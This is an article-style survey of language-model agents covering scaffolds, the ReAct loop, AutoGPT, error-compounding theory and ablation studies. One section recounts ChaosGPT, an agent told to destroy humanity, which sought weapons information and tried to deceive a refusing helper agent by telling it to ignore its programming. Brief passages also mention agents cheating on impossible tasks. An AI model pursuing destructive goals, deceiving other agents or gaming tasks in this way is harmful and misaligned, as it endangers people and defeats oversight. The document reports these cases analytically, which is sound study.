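# Autonomy and goal pursuit in agents built on language models

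## What a language-model agent is

A language-model agent is a system that works toward a goal by repeatedly calling a language model, carrying out the actions the model proposes and feeding the results back to it. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the best-known kind. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, sometimes over hundreds of steps, before it replies. An agent uses the same kind of language model as a chatbot but differs in the ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness.

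*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a pair $\langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$ of model and harness. The model contributes language understanding, reasoning and proposals for what to do next. The harness turns the outside world into text, chooses which text the model sees, runs the loop, executes actions, stores files and history, and checks for problems or blocks them. The idea of an agent is much older than language models, and the survey keeps the older test of whether a system perceives an environment, acts on it in pursuit of a goal and adjusts to what comes back. A single chatbot reply fails that test, as does a fixed script that runs the same way whatever happens.

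### One step of the model

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model uses these to compute the probability of each possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The model's context is everything available to it during this process. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of how OpenAI built Codex, notes that every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and reply combined, for one call.

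The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed while the agent runs. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the scaffold puts it back into the context. Codex does this by resending the whole conversation with each call.

A language model produces only text, so it relies on the scaffold to carry out actions. The scaffold lists the available tools in the context, with a name, a description and the required request format for each. Codex's list includes tools that run a command on the computer, update a plan and search the web. When the model's reply contains a correctly formatted request, known as a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. The scaffold can also refuse a tool call, which Guo and colleagues stress is only a proposal.

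### The loop, on a failing test

The standard form of this loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google whose title combines "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier work had mostly asked models either to reason in writing or to issue actions, while ReAct alternates the two. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of past observations and actions, and it chooses the next action using a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. An action from $\mathcal{L}$, called a thought, does not affect the environment or return an observation, and only adds text to the context for the next step.

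Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small calendar library. A short run might go like this.

| Step | What the model's text determines | What the scaffold determines |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: make the leap-year test pass | Nothing yet | Where the request sits in the context, after the standing instructions, the tool list and the name of the working folder |
| Thought: see what the test expects | Where to begin | That the thought stays in the record |
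| Tool call: run the test | The exact command | Whether the command may run, with what file and network access, and for how long |
| Result: February 2000 should have 29 days, the code gives 28 | Nothing | How much of the output goes into the context, and in what form |
| Thought: the code ignores the exception for years divisible by 400 | The diagnosis | That there is another call at all |
| Tool calls: edit the function, run the test again | The edit, and the choice to re-test | Whether the agent may write to that file |
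| Stop: a message reporting the repair | That this reply contains no tool call | That a reply without a tool call ends the run |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the scaffold sets the rule for stopping but the model triggers it. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* attributes the decision to stop to the harness, whereas Bolin describes a loop that runs until the model stops issuing tool calls. Designers usually add a hard limit too. Yao and colleagues let the model end a run with a "finish" action but cut it off after seven steps on one set of questions and five on another. The bare loop does not check the closing message against the test result. Designers who want that check have to build it, as they do separate planning and memory modules.

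Yao and colleagues tested the ReAct loop on a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, which they showed a handful of worked examples. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for written reasoning without tools. On the fact-checking set FEVER, it scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% and 56.3% respectively. The gains were larger in interactive tasks. ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Yao and colleagues also labelled a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning, including a pattern specific to the loop in which the model keeps repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

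*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of those gains. In its experiments, performance in tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task to be solved, and changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. On that evidence, ReAct describes how agents run well enough, but it is doubtful as an explanation of why they succeed. Because ReAct combined the loop, the thoughts and the examples from the start, it is also hard to tell how much each contributed.

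### Where the model's habits come from, and where the goal comes from

Training gives the model default tendencies before any scaffold is added. These are ways of behaving, such as refusing harmful requests or agreeing with the user, that appear unless something in the context changes them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that doing this well requires modelling the people and characters in the text, including their goals. The resulting model can continue a document in many different voices. Developers then train it on dialogues, adjusting the weights to make the kinds of replies that raters prefer more probable. Reinforcement learning does something similar with a score, for example by rewarding runs in which the model's code passes its tests.

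Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think the later training mainly selects and refines one character, the assistant, from the many that pretraining made available, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Some of the best evidence for it comes from training with unintended effects. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, this broad effect disappeared. A default can therefore extend well beyond the examples that produced it, which makes it hard to predict from a list of what a developer trained for. Outsiders rarely have even that list. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* calls the deliberate shaping of a model's character largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

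The goal of a particular run is supplied separately, as text. In Codex, each item in the context has a role, and the roles in decreasing order of priority are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex adds the programmer's request as a user message, after a description of the agent's permissions and a note of the working folder. No separate component stores the goal. Its influence depends on how the model was trained to treat such messages, and on whether the request, or a fair summary of it, is still in the context. The second condition can fail because Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter list of items meant to represent it.

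### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

Capability, autonomy and goal pursuit are distinct, though discussions of agents often conflate them. Capability is what an agent can do, autonomy is how much of the work it does without a person, and goal pursuit is how steadily it applies its capability to the goal it was given. AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, publicly demonstrated the difference between them.

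Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, reduces the program to a cycle in which it assembles a prompt from summarised information, has GPT-4 propose an action, executes it, and saves the input and output to a searchable memory. According to an early copy of the project's readme, *Auto-GPT*, the user normally typed "NEXT COMMAND" to authorise each further action, but could start the program in "continuous" mode to skip the approvals. This made the program more autonomous without changing the model or its tools. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023), a taxonomy of such systems, grades different aspects of autonomy separately. It places AutoGPT at the top level, 2, for breaking goals into tasks, but at 0 for orchestrating who carries them out, because a single agent works down the list.

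In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reconstructed the main prompt. It contains a name and role for the model, a list of goals, and instructions to decide everything "independently without seeking user assistance" and to prefer simple strategies "with no legal complications". It also lists twenty commands, including web search, running Python files and sending a tweet. Each reply must contain a thought, a plan, some self-criticism and one command. The developer then ran the prompt by hand through GPT-4 and found much of it unused or broken. The scaffold used further model calls as helper agents but didn't pass them the search results they needed, and the main model could have made all of their decisions itself. Removing the helpers cut the number of calls roughly in half, and the developer thought the simpler version worked much better. This was one person's informal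 test, but it is a fair example of scaffolding that seems to add capability but doesn't.

An agent's performance depends partly on its model. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) compared AutoGPT-style agents running on several models, and GPT-4 did best. But even a stronger model with proper tools can fall well short of working independently, however much autonomy it is given. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 95% of the company's coding interview questions when given 100 tries at each. On agentic tasks such as setting up another language model on a rented server, it failed all 100 trials, although it completed some substeps.

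ChaosGPT was AutoGPT with a different goal. In April 2023 a user gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and ran it in continuous mode. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* describes a video of the run. The agent searched for the most destructive weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It also started a helper agent on GPT-3.5 to research weapons, but the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. The helper still refused, and ChaosGPT resumed searching alone. When Vice reported on it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

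The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed the agent's harmlessness to a lack of "both the intelligence and the means". The model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, lacked the intelligence to plan such harm, and the scaffold's search box and Twitter account did not provide the means to carry it out.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the main agent ran on GPT-3.5, as did the agent that refused. If so, the same model accepted the goal in one context and turned down part of it in another, most likely because the main agent had been given an elaborate villain's role. The article also notes that ChaosGPT planned to manipulate people only within the law. This may reflect AutoGPT's default prompt, which asked for strategies without legal complications, rather than a scruple.

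ChaosGPT's plan is weak evidence that the model was committed to it. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a line about hiding a secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard example of a runaway AI's aim. They find it extremely implausible that training had instilled that goal and think the model drew on stories about AI. ChaosGPT's plan may also have come from such stories. ChaosGPT still ran real searches and posted real tweets, and its loop kept running after the helper's refusal stopped one subtask.

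### The agents of 2026

The loop has changed little, but models now learn much more of it through training. Yao and colleagues found an early example. Smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct than with the three other prompting methods tested, but after further training on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four. Guo and colleagues describe developers now doing such training on a large scale, using interactive environments to teach models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. Scaffolds also do more than before. They manage long histories, restrict what commands can access and, in some systems, route work among several models. Codex even includes instructions written for particular models. A model may now have learned a planning habit that a 2023 scaffold had to spell out, which makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to the model and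 how much to the scaffold.

### Two questions

AutoGPT's idle helpers and GPT-4o's failed trials raise the question of how much of an agent's ability, and of its steadiness in pursuing a goal, comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Theory can show what repeated calls could add in principle, but not what they add in practice. Tests that add or remove a single part of a scaffold give better evidence of this, and experiments that change the scaffold while holding the model fixed, or the reverse, directly compare the two contributions. Timed tasks measure how long a piece of work the whole agent can finish, but do not by themselves separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Experiments on goal pursuit test whether an agent uses the ability it has.

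ChaosGPT's helper raises the other question, whether a scaffold can override the tendencies a model acquired in training. In controlled experiments, researchers can give the same model the same request inside and outside a scaffold and count the refusals. Open-ended trials, in which an agent runs a business or a project for weeks, show which habits appear in unscripted situations, but they have few runs and many uncontrolled causes. Researchers can also assign an impossible task and see whether the agent fails honestly or cheats to meet the goal. Investigations of real incidents have the highest stakes and the weakest controls, since nobody can rerun the event with a different scaffold.

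## Theory of what repeated calls to a model can add

Running a model in a loop gives it more chances to make progress and also more chances to go wrong. The simplest account of how errors accumulate treats a run as a chain of $n$ steps, each of which succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and counts the run as a failure if any step fails. The run then succeeds with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.99$, a 10-step run succeeds 90% of the time and a 69-step run only half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the longest run that succeeds with probability $s$:

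$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

They point out that small gains in $p$ matter a great deal once $p$ is high. Going from 0.99 to 0.995 would hardly show on an ordinary test, but it doubles the halfway point to about 138 steps.

A scaffold can get the same effect from an unchanged model by checking each step. If a checker catches and repairs a share $c$ of errors, the chance that a step ends up right rises from $p$ to $1-(1-p)(1-c)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, this is 0.999, and the halfway point moves from 69 steps to about 693. However, the formula assumes that the checker never spoils a correct step. If it also spoils 1% of correct steps, success per step falls to 0.9891 and the halfway point to about 63 steps, which is worse than with no checker.

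The checker is usually the same model with a different prompt, so $c$ depends on the model as well as the scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, the weakest, corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest corrected only 16.7%. The errors that a strong model still makes may be harder to spot. At $c = 0.167$, the halfway point would move only from 69 steps to 83. The survey reports better results when a check uses more than the model's unaided judgement, as when a scaffold compares several candidate database queries.

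### Repeated sampling and voting

A scaffold can make several attempts at a task instead of repairing one. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried this with the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues when it made one attempt at each, and 56% at least once when it made 250.

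That is a large gain, but the formula predicts 82% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 250. It overshoots because 15.9% is an average across issues. The model fixes some issues easily and others almost never, and further attempts at the hard ones add very little.

A correct answer among 250 attempts is also useless unless the scaffold can recognise it. Picking an attempt at random would bring the success rate back to 15.9%. Brown and colleagues found that generating more correct answers directly improves performance in coding and formal proofs, where a program can verify the answer. No such program exists for business plans, so a scaffold has to rely on the model's own judgement or on a vote among the attempts.

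Voting works when the right answer is also the most common one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made separate calls for each move, gave each call only the information needed for that move, and sampled answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability $p > 0.5$ and faces a single rival, it wins with probability

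$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million per move, which makes a perfect million-move run about 99% likely. MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error, using a relatively small model. Leading models given the whole puzzle to solve by themselves had failed beyond five or six disks.

The scaffold accounts for most of that difference. But Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into steps in advance, and the formula requires independent samples. MAKER discarded malformed answers partly because they might indicate errors that several samples would share.

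### Half-lives

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) tested a continuous version of $p^n$ on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. His model has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failure for every minute a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate.

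The model predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

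In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the hazard rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, in which the hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every agent, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

Even so, the hazard within each task might not be falling. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but half of the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the rest have a half-life of ten hours. The agent soon fails most of the first group, so successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the second, and the combined curve flattens. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of this type cannot distinguish a falling hazard within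 tasks from a mix of tasks with different constant hazards, however much data there is.

In Zhao's model, if the hazard (the rate of failure at each moment, given no failure so far) is constant within tasks, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the equivalent single task is longer than two hours, and if it rises, that task is shorter than two hours. No agent in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. Five leading models in the older of two data releases showed some evidence of a rising hazard, but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

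Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants derived much of its mathematics. It makes strong assumptions, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length. A rising hazard could also just mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time. The half-life is still a useful approximation, but it is weak evidence about what goes wrong during a run.

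### Errors that cause more errors

To study directly what happens within a run, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

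To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a clean history. They call the effect self-conditioning. It makes further mistakes more likely after the first, but doesn't change the chance of a run with no mistakes, which is what $p^n$ measures. Smaller models also lost accuracy by turn 100 when the history was clean, so $p^n$ with a fixed $p$ is too optimistic for them.

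Retries can depend on each other too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models often repeat a tool call that has just failed, and attributes 83% of the effect to the text of the call, which the model copies from its context. Deleting the failed call restores the context that led to it, so a model that always picks its most likely output will make the same call again. Such retries don't count as extra attempts in the repeated-sampling formula $1-(1-p)^k$.

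A single $p$ is also too crude. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated three abilities that long runs require. Errors in recognising duplicate records increased with the length of the run, while errors in processing the current record stayed roughly stable. The models kept a counter without mistakes until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, and then they failed in every trial.

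Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without such reasoning, removing older turns from the context reduced the effect, but a scaffold can do this only if the task no longer depends on those turns. Asking models to re-check their totals gave mixed results, and majority voting helped only slightly.

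Agents also recover from many of their errors, which $p^n$ does not allow for. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Recovery probably contributed to the successes, but easier tasks would raise both the recovery rate and the success rate.

### A search that one pass cannot perform

So far the loop has only made a model more reliable at steps it can already perform. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, argue that the loop can also solve problems that the model could not solve alone even if it made no mistakes. Their example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a network of $N$ points joined by one-way links contains a route from point $s$ to point $t$.

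The model only reports whether a direct link runs from one given point to another. The scaffold uses these reports to run a breadth-first search. It finds the points that $s$ links to, then the new points that those link to, and continues until it finds no new ones. If $t$ is among the points it found, a route exists. The search needs at most $N^2$ calls and enough memory to record which points it has visited.

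The harder half of the proof concerns a model that must answer from the whole network without a scaffold. Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, can reproduce any such pass.

Gai and colleagues also let the model write up to $\lceil c \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, where $n$ is the input length and $c$ is a constant. The number of possible texts of that length grows only polynomially with $n$, so a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit can check them all in parallel. A chain of thought this short therefore adds no power in this sense.

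Reachability is NL-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NL}$, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If the unaided model could solve every reachability problem, all of $\mathsf{NL}$ would lie inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Complexity theorists widely believe it does not, but nobody has proved this, so the theorem is conditional.

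The theorem is also narrow in ways that matter for agents. It covers chains of thought of logarithmic length, which gain only a fixed number of tokens each time the input doubles in length. It does not cover chains as long as the 32,000 tokens per turn that Sinha and colleagues allowed their reasoning models. It also concerns solving every possible network, so a model that cannot do this could still solve most of the networks it is given. The search is a textbook algorithm that a programmer has to supply, and Gai and colleagues left the model only table lookups, so nearly all of the added ability comes from the scaffold.

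### Training a model on the scaffold's work

Gai and colleagues then tested whether training can move a scaffold's benefits into the model. They recorded the runs of a "teacher", a model inside a scaffold, and trained a "student" model to write out the same records without the scaffold. The first experiments used tiny transformers with about 0.68 million parameters.

One task was to produce Dyck strings of 64 brackets of four kinds, with every bracket correctly closed. The other was Sokoban on a five-by-five grid, where a player pushes a box to a target. A scaffold called VGB estimated how likely the model was to finish correctly after each proposed step, and tended to retract steps that lowered the estimate. Another scaffold used A* search, which explores the most promising position first, and considered only the two moves that the model ranked highest. The tests included familiar cases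 and cases with different bracket frequencies or longer puzzle solutions.

The A* teacher solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the shifted ones. Students that learned only from the teachers' records did worse than the original model without a scaffold. Students that started from the original model stayed at about its level. Training on twenty times as many records barely changed these results, and neither longer training nor a different mix of data closed the gap.

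Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones outperformed the VGB teacher, but the best A* student still trailed its teacher by 13 percentage points. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that sufficiently large students match their teachers. Simpler scaffolds were easier to learn. When the teacher deleted the last four brackets after an error and tried again, a student of the same size reached 97.0% on familiar strings, compared with the teacher's 99.6%, and 67.7% on shifted strings, compared with the teacher's 87.3%.

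The clearest improvement came from a longer chain of thought. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model trained to write out 18 steps before answering did worse than the scaffold, while one trained to write out 19 matched it. The scaffold had an unrealistic advantage because it compared each proposed step with the correct one.

Gai and colleagues found a similar gap with a pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. Their scaffold, Branching, prompted the model for several independent solutions and then for new solutions that combined them. With 85 calls it solved 43.6% of the problems, against about 31% for a single attempt. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%. A student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the teacher, though it may have been better at mathematics to begin with.

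The theorem does not directly explain these failures, because it applies to short chains of thought and inputs of unlimited size. The A* students wrote out an entire search before answering, and the five-by-five board has a fixed size. The students may have struggled because long records are hard to imitate. Gai and colleagues tried only imitation, and they defend this choice by citing a proof that imitation is optimal when the student has enough capacity.

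Other training has been more successful at teaching models to work through steps in order. In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not complete even four additions in one call, while R1, a related model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first, completed over 100. Models can therefore be trained to do at least some of what an external loop provides, though their replies are longer.

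### Applying the theory to deployed agents

The formulas need inputs that are rarely available for real work. A software project is not divided in advance into steps with known error rates, and its developers may have no reliable way to recognise a correct result. The separation theorem also does not predict how much a particular model will gain. Gai and colleagues also tried Branching on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write Olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls brought no clear improvement, but a tree of 40 calls did. All of this theory also treats failure as a lack of ability, and has no term for an agent that could do the task but pursues something else.

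Deployed agents also change things outside their context. A search over brackets can undo a bad step by deleting it, but an agent that has altered a database has to alter it again. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents partway through a task, after the agents had stored a wrong value, then edited the record of the run and let another model continue. When they added a note that admitted the error and gave the correct value, the model got 66% of the next few items right, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. When they instead rewrote the record as if the agent had stored the correct value all along, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% when they left the error in the record.

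## Tests of single scaffold parts

Checks, retries and searches can in principle extend what a fixed model does. Researchers test whether the corresponding parts of real scaffolds help by using ablation, in which they switch off or change one part, keep the model and everything else the same, and compare the results. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) sorts the code around a model into the control loop, tool definitions, state management and context strategy. Many scaffolds add planning, checking and delegation. The parts other than the control loop work roughly as follows.

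| Part | What goes in | What comes out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | A tool call | The result of the action, as text | The model gets the format wrong, or no result comes back |
| Context management and memory | The history of this run, or notes from earlier ones | A text short enough for the context | It leaves out something the model needs |
| Planning | The goal | A list of steps, or a required way of working | The plan is too vague, or the agent doesn't follow it |
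| Reflection and checking | A failed attempt or a finished draft | A critique, or a pass or fail | The check misses the error |
| Delegation | A subtask | A report from another agent | The helper lacks information, or costs more than it saves |

Most agents combine several of these parts, so it is rarely clear which one produced a good result. Rodionov (2026) had this problem with an earlier agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. That agent combined a model of the puzzle written as code, regular simplification of that code, and exact replay of past moves as a check. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov built four nested versions of the agent to separate the effects of these parts.

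Even when a switch turns off exactly one part of a scaffold, a small ablation is hard to interpret unless researchers also record whether the part did anything. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a scaffold they built for models small enough to run on a laptop. They set tasks meant to trigger individual parts of it, and scored each run from 0 to 1 using automatic checks on the files it left behind. One part limits how much of a very large file the model can read into its context. It never acted in twelve runs, because the model wrote a short script to process the file instead. The average score was still 0.67 with the part off and 0.33 with it on, purely because of variation between runs. An older switch, meant to turn off Mingbird's detection of repeated actions, disabled one rule and left six others running.

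### The tool interface

SWE-agent, a scaffold from 2024, gave the model special commands for viewing, searching and editing code instead of only an ordinary command line. Guo and colleagues credit it with the first experimental demonstration that redesigning the interface can substantially raise a fixed model's score on SWE-bench. Developers have since disagreed about which tools matter. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) counts three contradictory claims about editing tools, a plain command line and code execution. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), an observational study of ninety agent runs that built the same web application, attributes success on the first try to the model's reasoning effort rather than its access to tools.

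An interface also determines how the model learns that something has gone wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared runs in which the same model attempted the same task under different scaffolds. In one pair, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had to move a text box in an image. Both times it started the image editor GIMP without an instruction to quit, and the command hung. PI, a sparse scaffold with four tools, sets no time limit on commands, so the run waited without output until the 40-minute deadline. The other scaffold, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and told the model that it had timed out. Kimi worked out the cause, found that GIMP had by luck already written the image, checked it and passed in 11 minutes. Such hangs were common, and 34 PI runs on two benchmarks ended during a command that never returned.

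Small differences in a tool's format can hurt performance just as much. OpenHands, another open-source scaffold, gives the model one general file editor, and Kimi often called it without the text to insert. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures. This happened in 55 runs, 48 of them after Kimi had made this mistake, and only one scored above zero. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the editor's effect, but the failed calls are visible in the logs.

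A change to the tools can also alter how many tokens and tool calls an agent uses without changing how many tasks it solves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, on the same unchanged model. One release rewrote the search tools and the way the scaffold presents tool results. Tokens per task rose by 52% and tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6, but the agent solved 26% of the tasks both before and after the release. Every change had passed the project's automatic tests, because they checked whether the tools worked, not how a model would use them.

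Wang and Huang tried telling a two-billion-parameter model at the start that the computer ran Windows. Invalid commands fell from 1.00 to 0.33 per run, but the score did not detectably change. Mingbird already gave the model a hint after its first failed command, and the model usually recovered.

A poor tool interface gives the model more to get right, even though the interface does little of the reasoning. Stronger models can compensate for some omissions. In PI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set explicit time limits on 56–67% of its commands, and its best results on two of the three benchmarks came in PI. However, even a strong model cannot respond to a failure if the scaffold never calls it again.

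### Context management and memory

A scaffold can shorten the context by deleting old material, cutting long tool results or asking a model to summarise the history. Each method saves tokens but requires a guess about what the model will need later.

Mingbird cuts long command output to the last 2,500 characters and tells the model that it can send the full output to a file and search it. Wang and Huang tested this rule on two tasks in which the cut removed the important lines. In one task, the model followed the advice and scored 0.62, compared with 0.48 when it received longer output. In the other, it ignored the advice and invented three plausible error messages that were not in the log, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.35. Each average covers only three runs, but the invented messages show how cutting output to save context can lead to a confident wrong answer. Wang and Huang propose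 that the scaffold should always save long output to a file instead of relying on the model to do so.

Qwen Code's summariser had a bug that let the history grow without limit. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the release that fixed it, along with several other bugs, used 26% fewer tokens per task but solved about the same share of tasks.

Recent models have larger contexts, so scaffolds may rarely need to summarise. When Kimi ran in openJiuwen, the scaffold compressed its history in one of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, and in one of 120 on another benchmark. The Terminal-Bench summary reduced 1,450 messages to three, and about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. It kept the location of the output, the measured scores, the rejected alternatives and a point at which to resume. The agent still failed the task, on the same two tests that Kimi failed when it ran in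 PI.

To use memory between runs, a scaffold has to retrieve the right notes at the right time. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) measures how much agents improve at financial work when they can build up experience over a series of related tasks. All the scaffolds it compares gained more on the fourth to sixth tasks of a series (12 to 24 points) than on the first three. Letta, which includes all its core memory in every model call, reached the highest final score. GenericAgent, the cheapest, sometimes failed to look up experience that it had stored.

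Storing notes takes no reasoning, but deciding what to keep and when to look it up does, unless the scaffold puts everything in the context. Larger contexts make this practical for longer, but they cannot replace memory between runs, because a new run starts without the old history.

### Planning and scripted work

A scaffold can leave planning to the model, remind it to plan, or fix the steps in advance. Agentless, a 2024 program for repairing software, fixes the steps: the model locates the faulty code, writes several possible repairs and helps select one, always in that order. Li and colleagues describe its results as competitive, and Wang and Huang cite it as an example of a deliberately narrow scaffold outperforming more autonomous ones. This approach works because most software repairs follow a similar course, but it cannot add a step that its programmers did not foresee if a task requires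 one.

The evidence for reminders is weaker. Mingbird reminds the model to keep its to-do list up to date before it finishes. In the ablation of Mingbird's checks on finished work, the reminder added 0.045 to the score, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to 0.111, so it may have had no effect.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five degrees of guidance with the same agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. The agent had to choose 10,000 training examples for a fixed vision-language model from a pool of 665,000. It had ten attempts per session, saw the benchmark scores after each, and kept its best attempt. For comparison, random choices averaged 31.9 points, and training on the whole pool gave 37.1.

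| Guidance | What the agent had to do | Mean score | Best score | Attempts that cited evidence | Attempts at a new kind of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | Follow the basic loop | 33.7 | 34.0 | 57% | 27% |
| List of strategies | Consider it, if useful | 33.8 | 34.0 | 51% | 43% |
| Summaries of research papers | Consult them, if useful | 33.6 | 33.7 | 70% | 38% |
| Self-research protocol | State an observation, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each change | 32.9 | 33.3 | 91% | 34% |
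| Paper-adaptation protocol | Choose a published method each time and adapt it | 34.0 | 34.9 | 100% | 67% |

Optional advice changed the agent's plans more than its actions. The agent named more ambitious strategies, then usually went back to adjusting how many examples came from each source. The paper-adaptation protocol did change what the agent tried. In the best session with that protocol, the agent selected the examples that were hardest for the model, then removed the most extreme ones as probable errors. This beat two published methods that had used ten times as much data.

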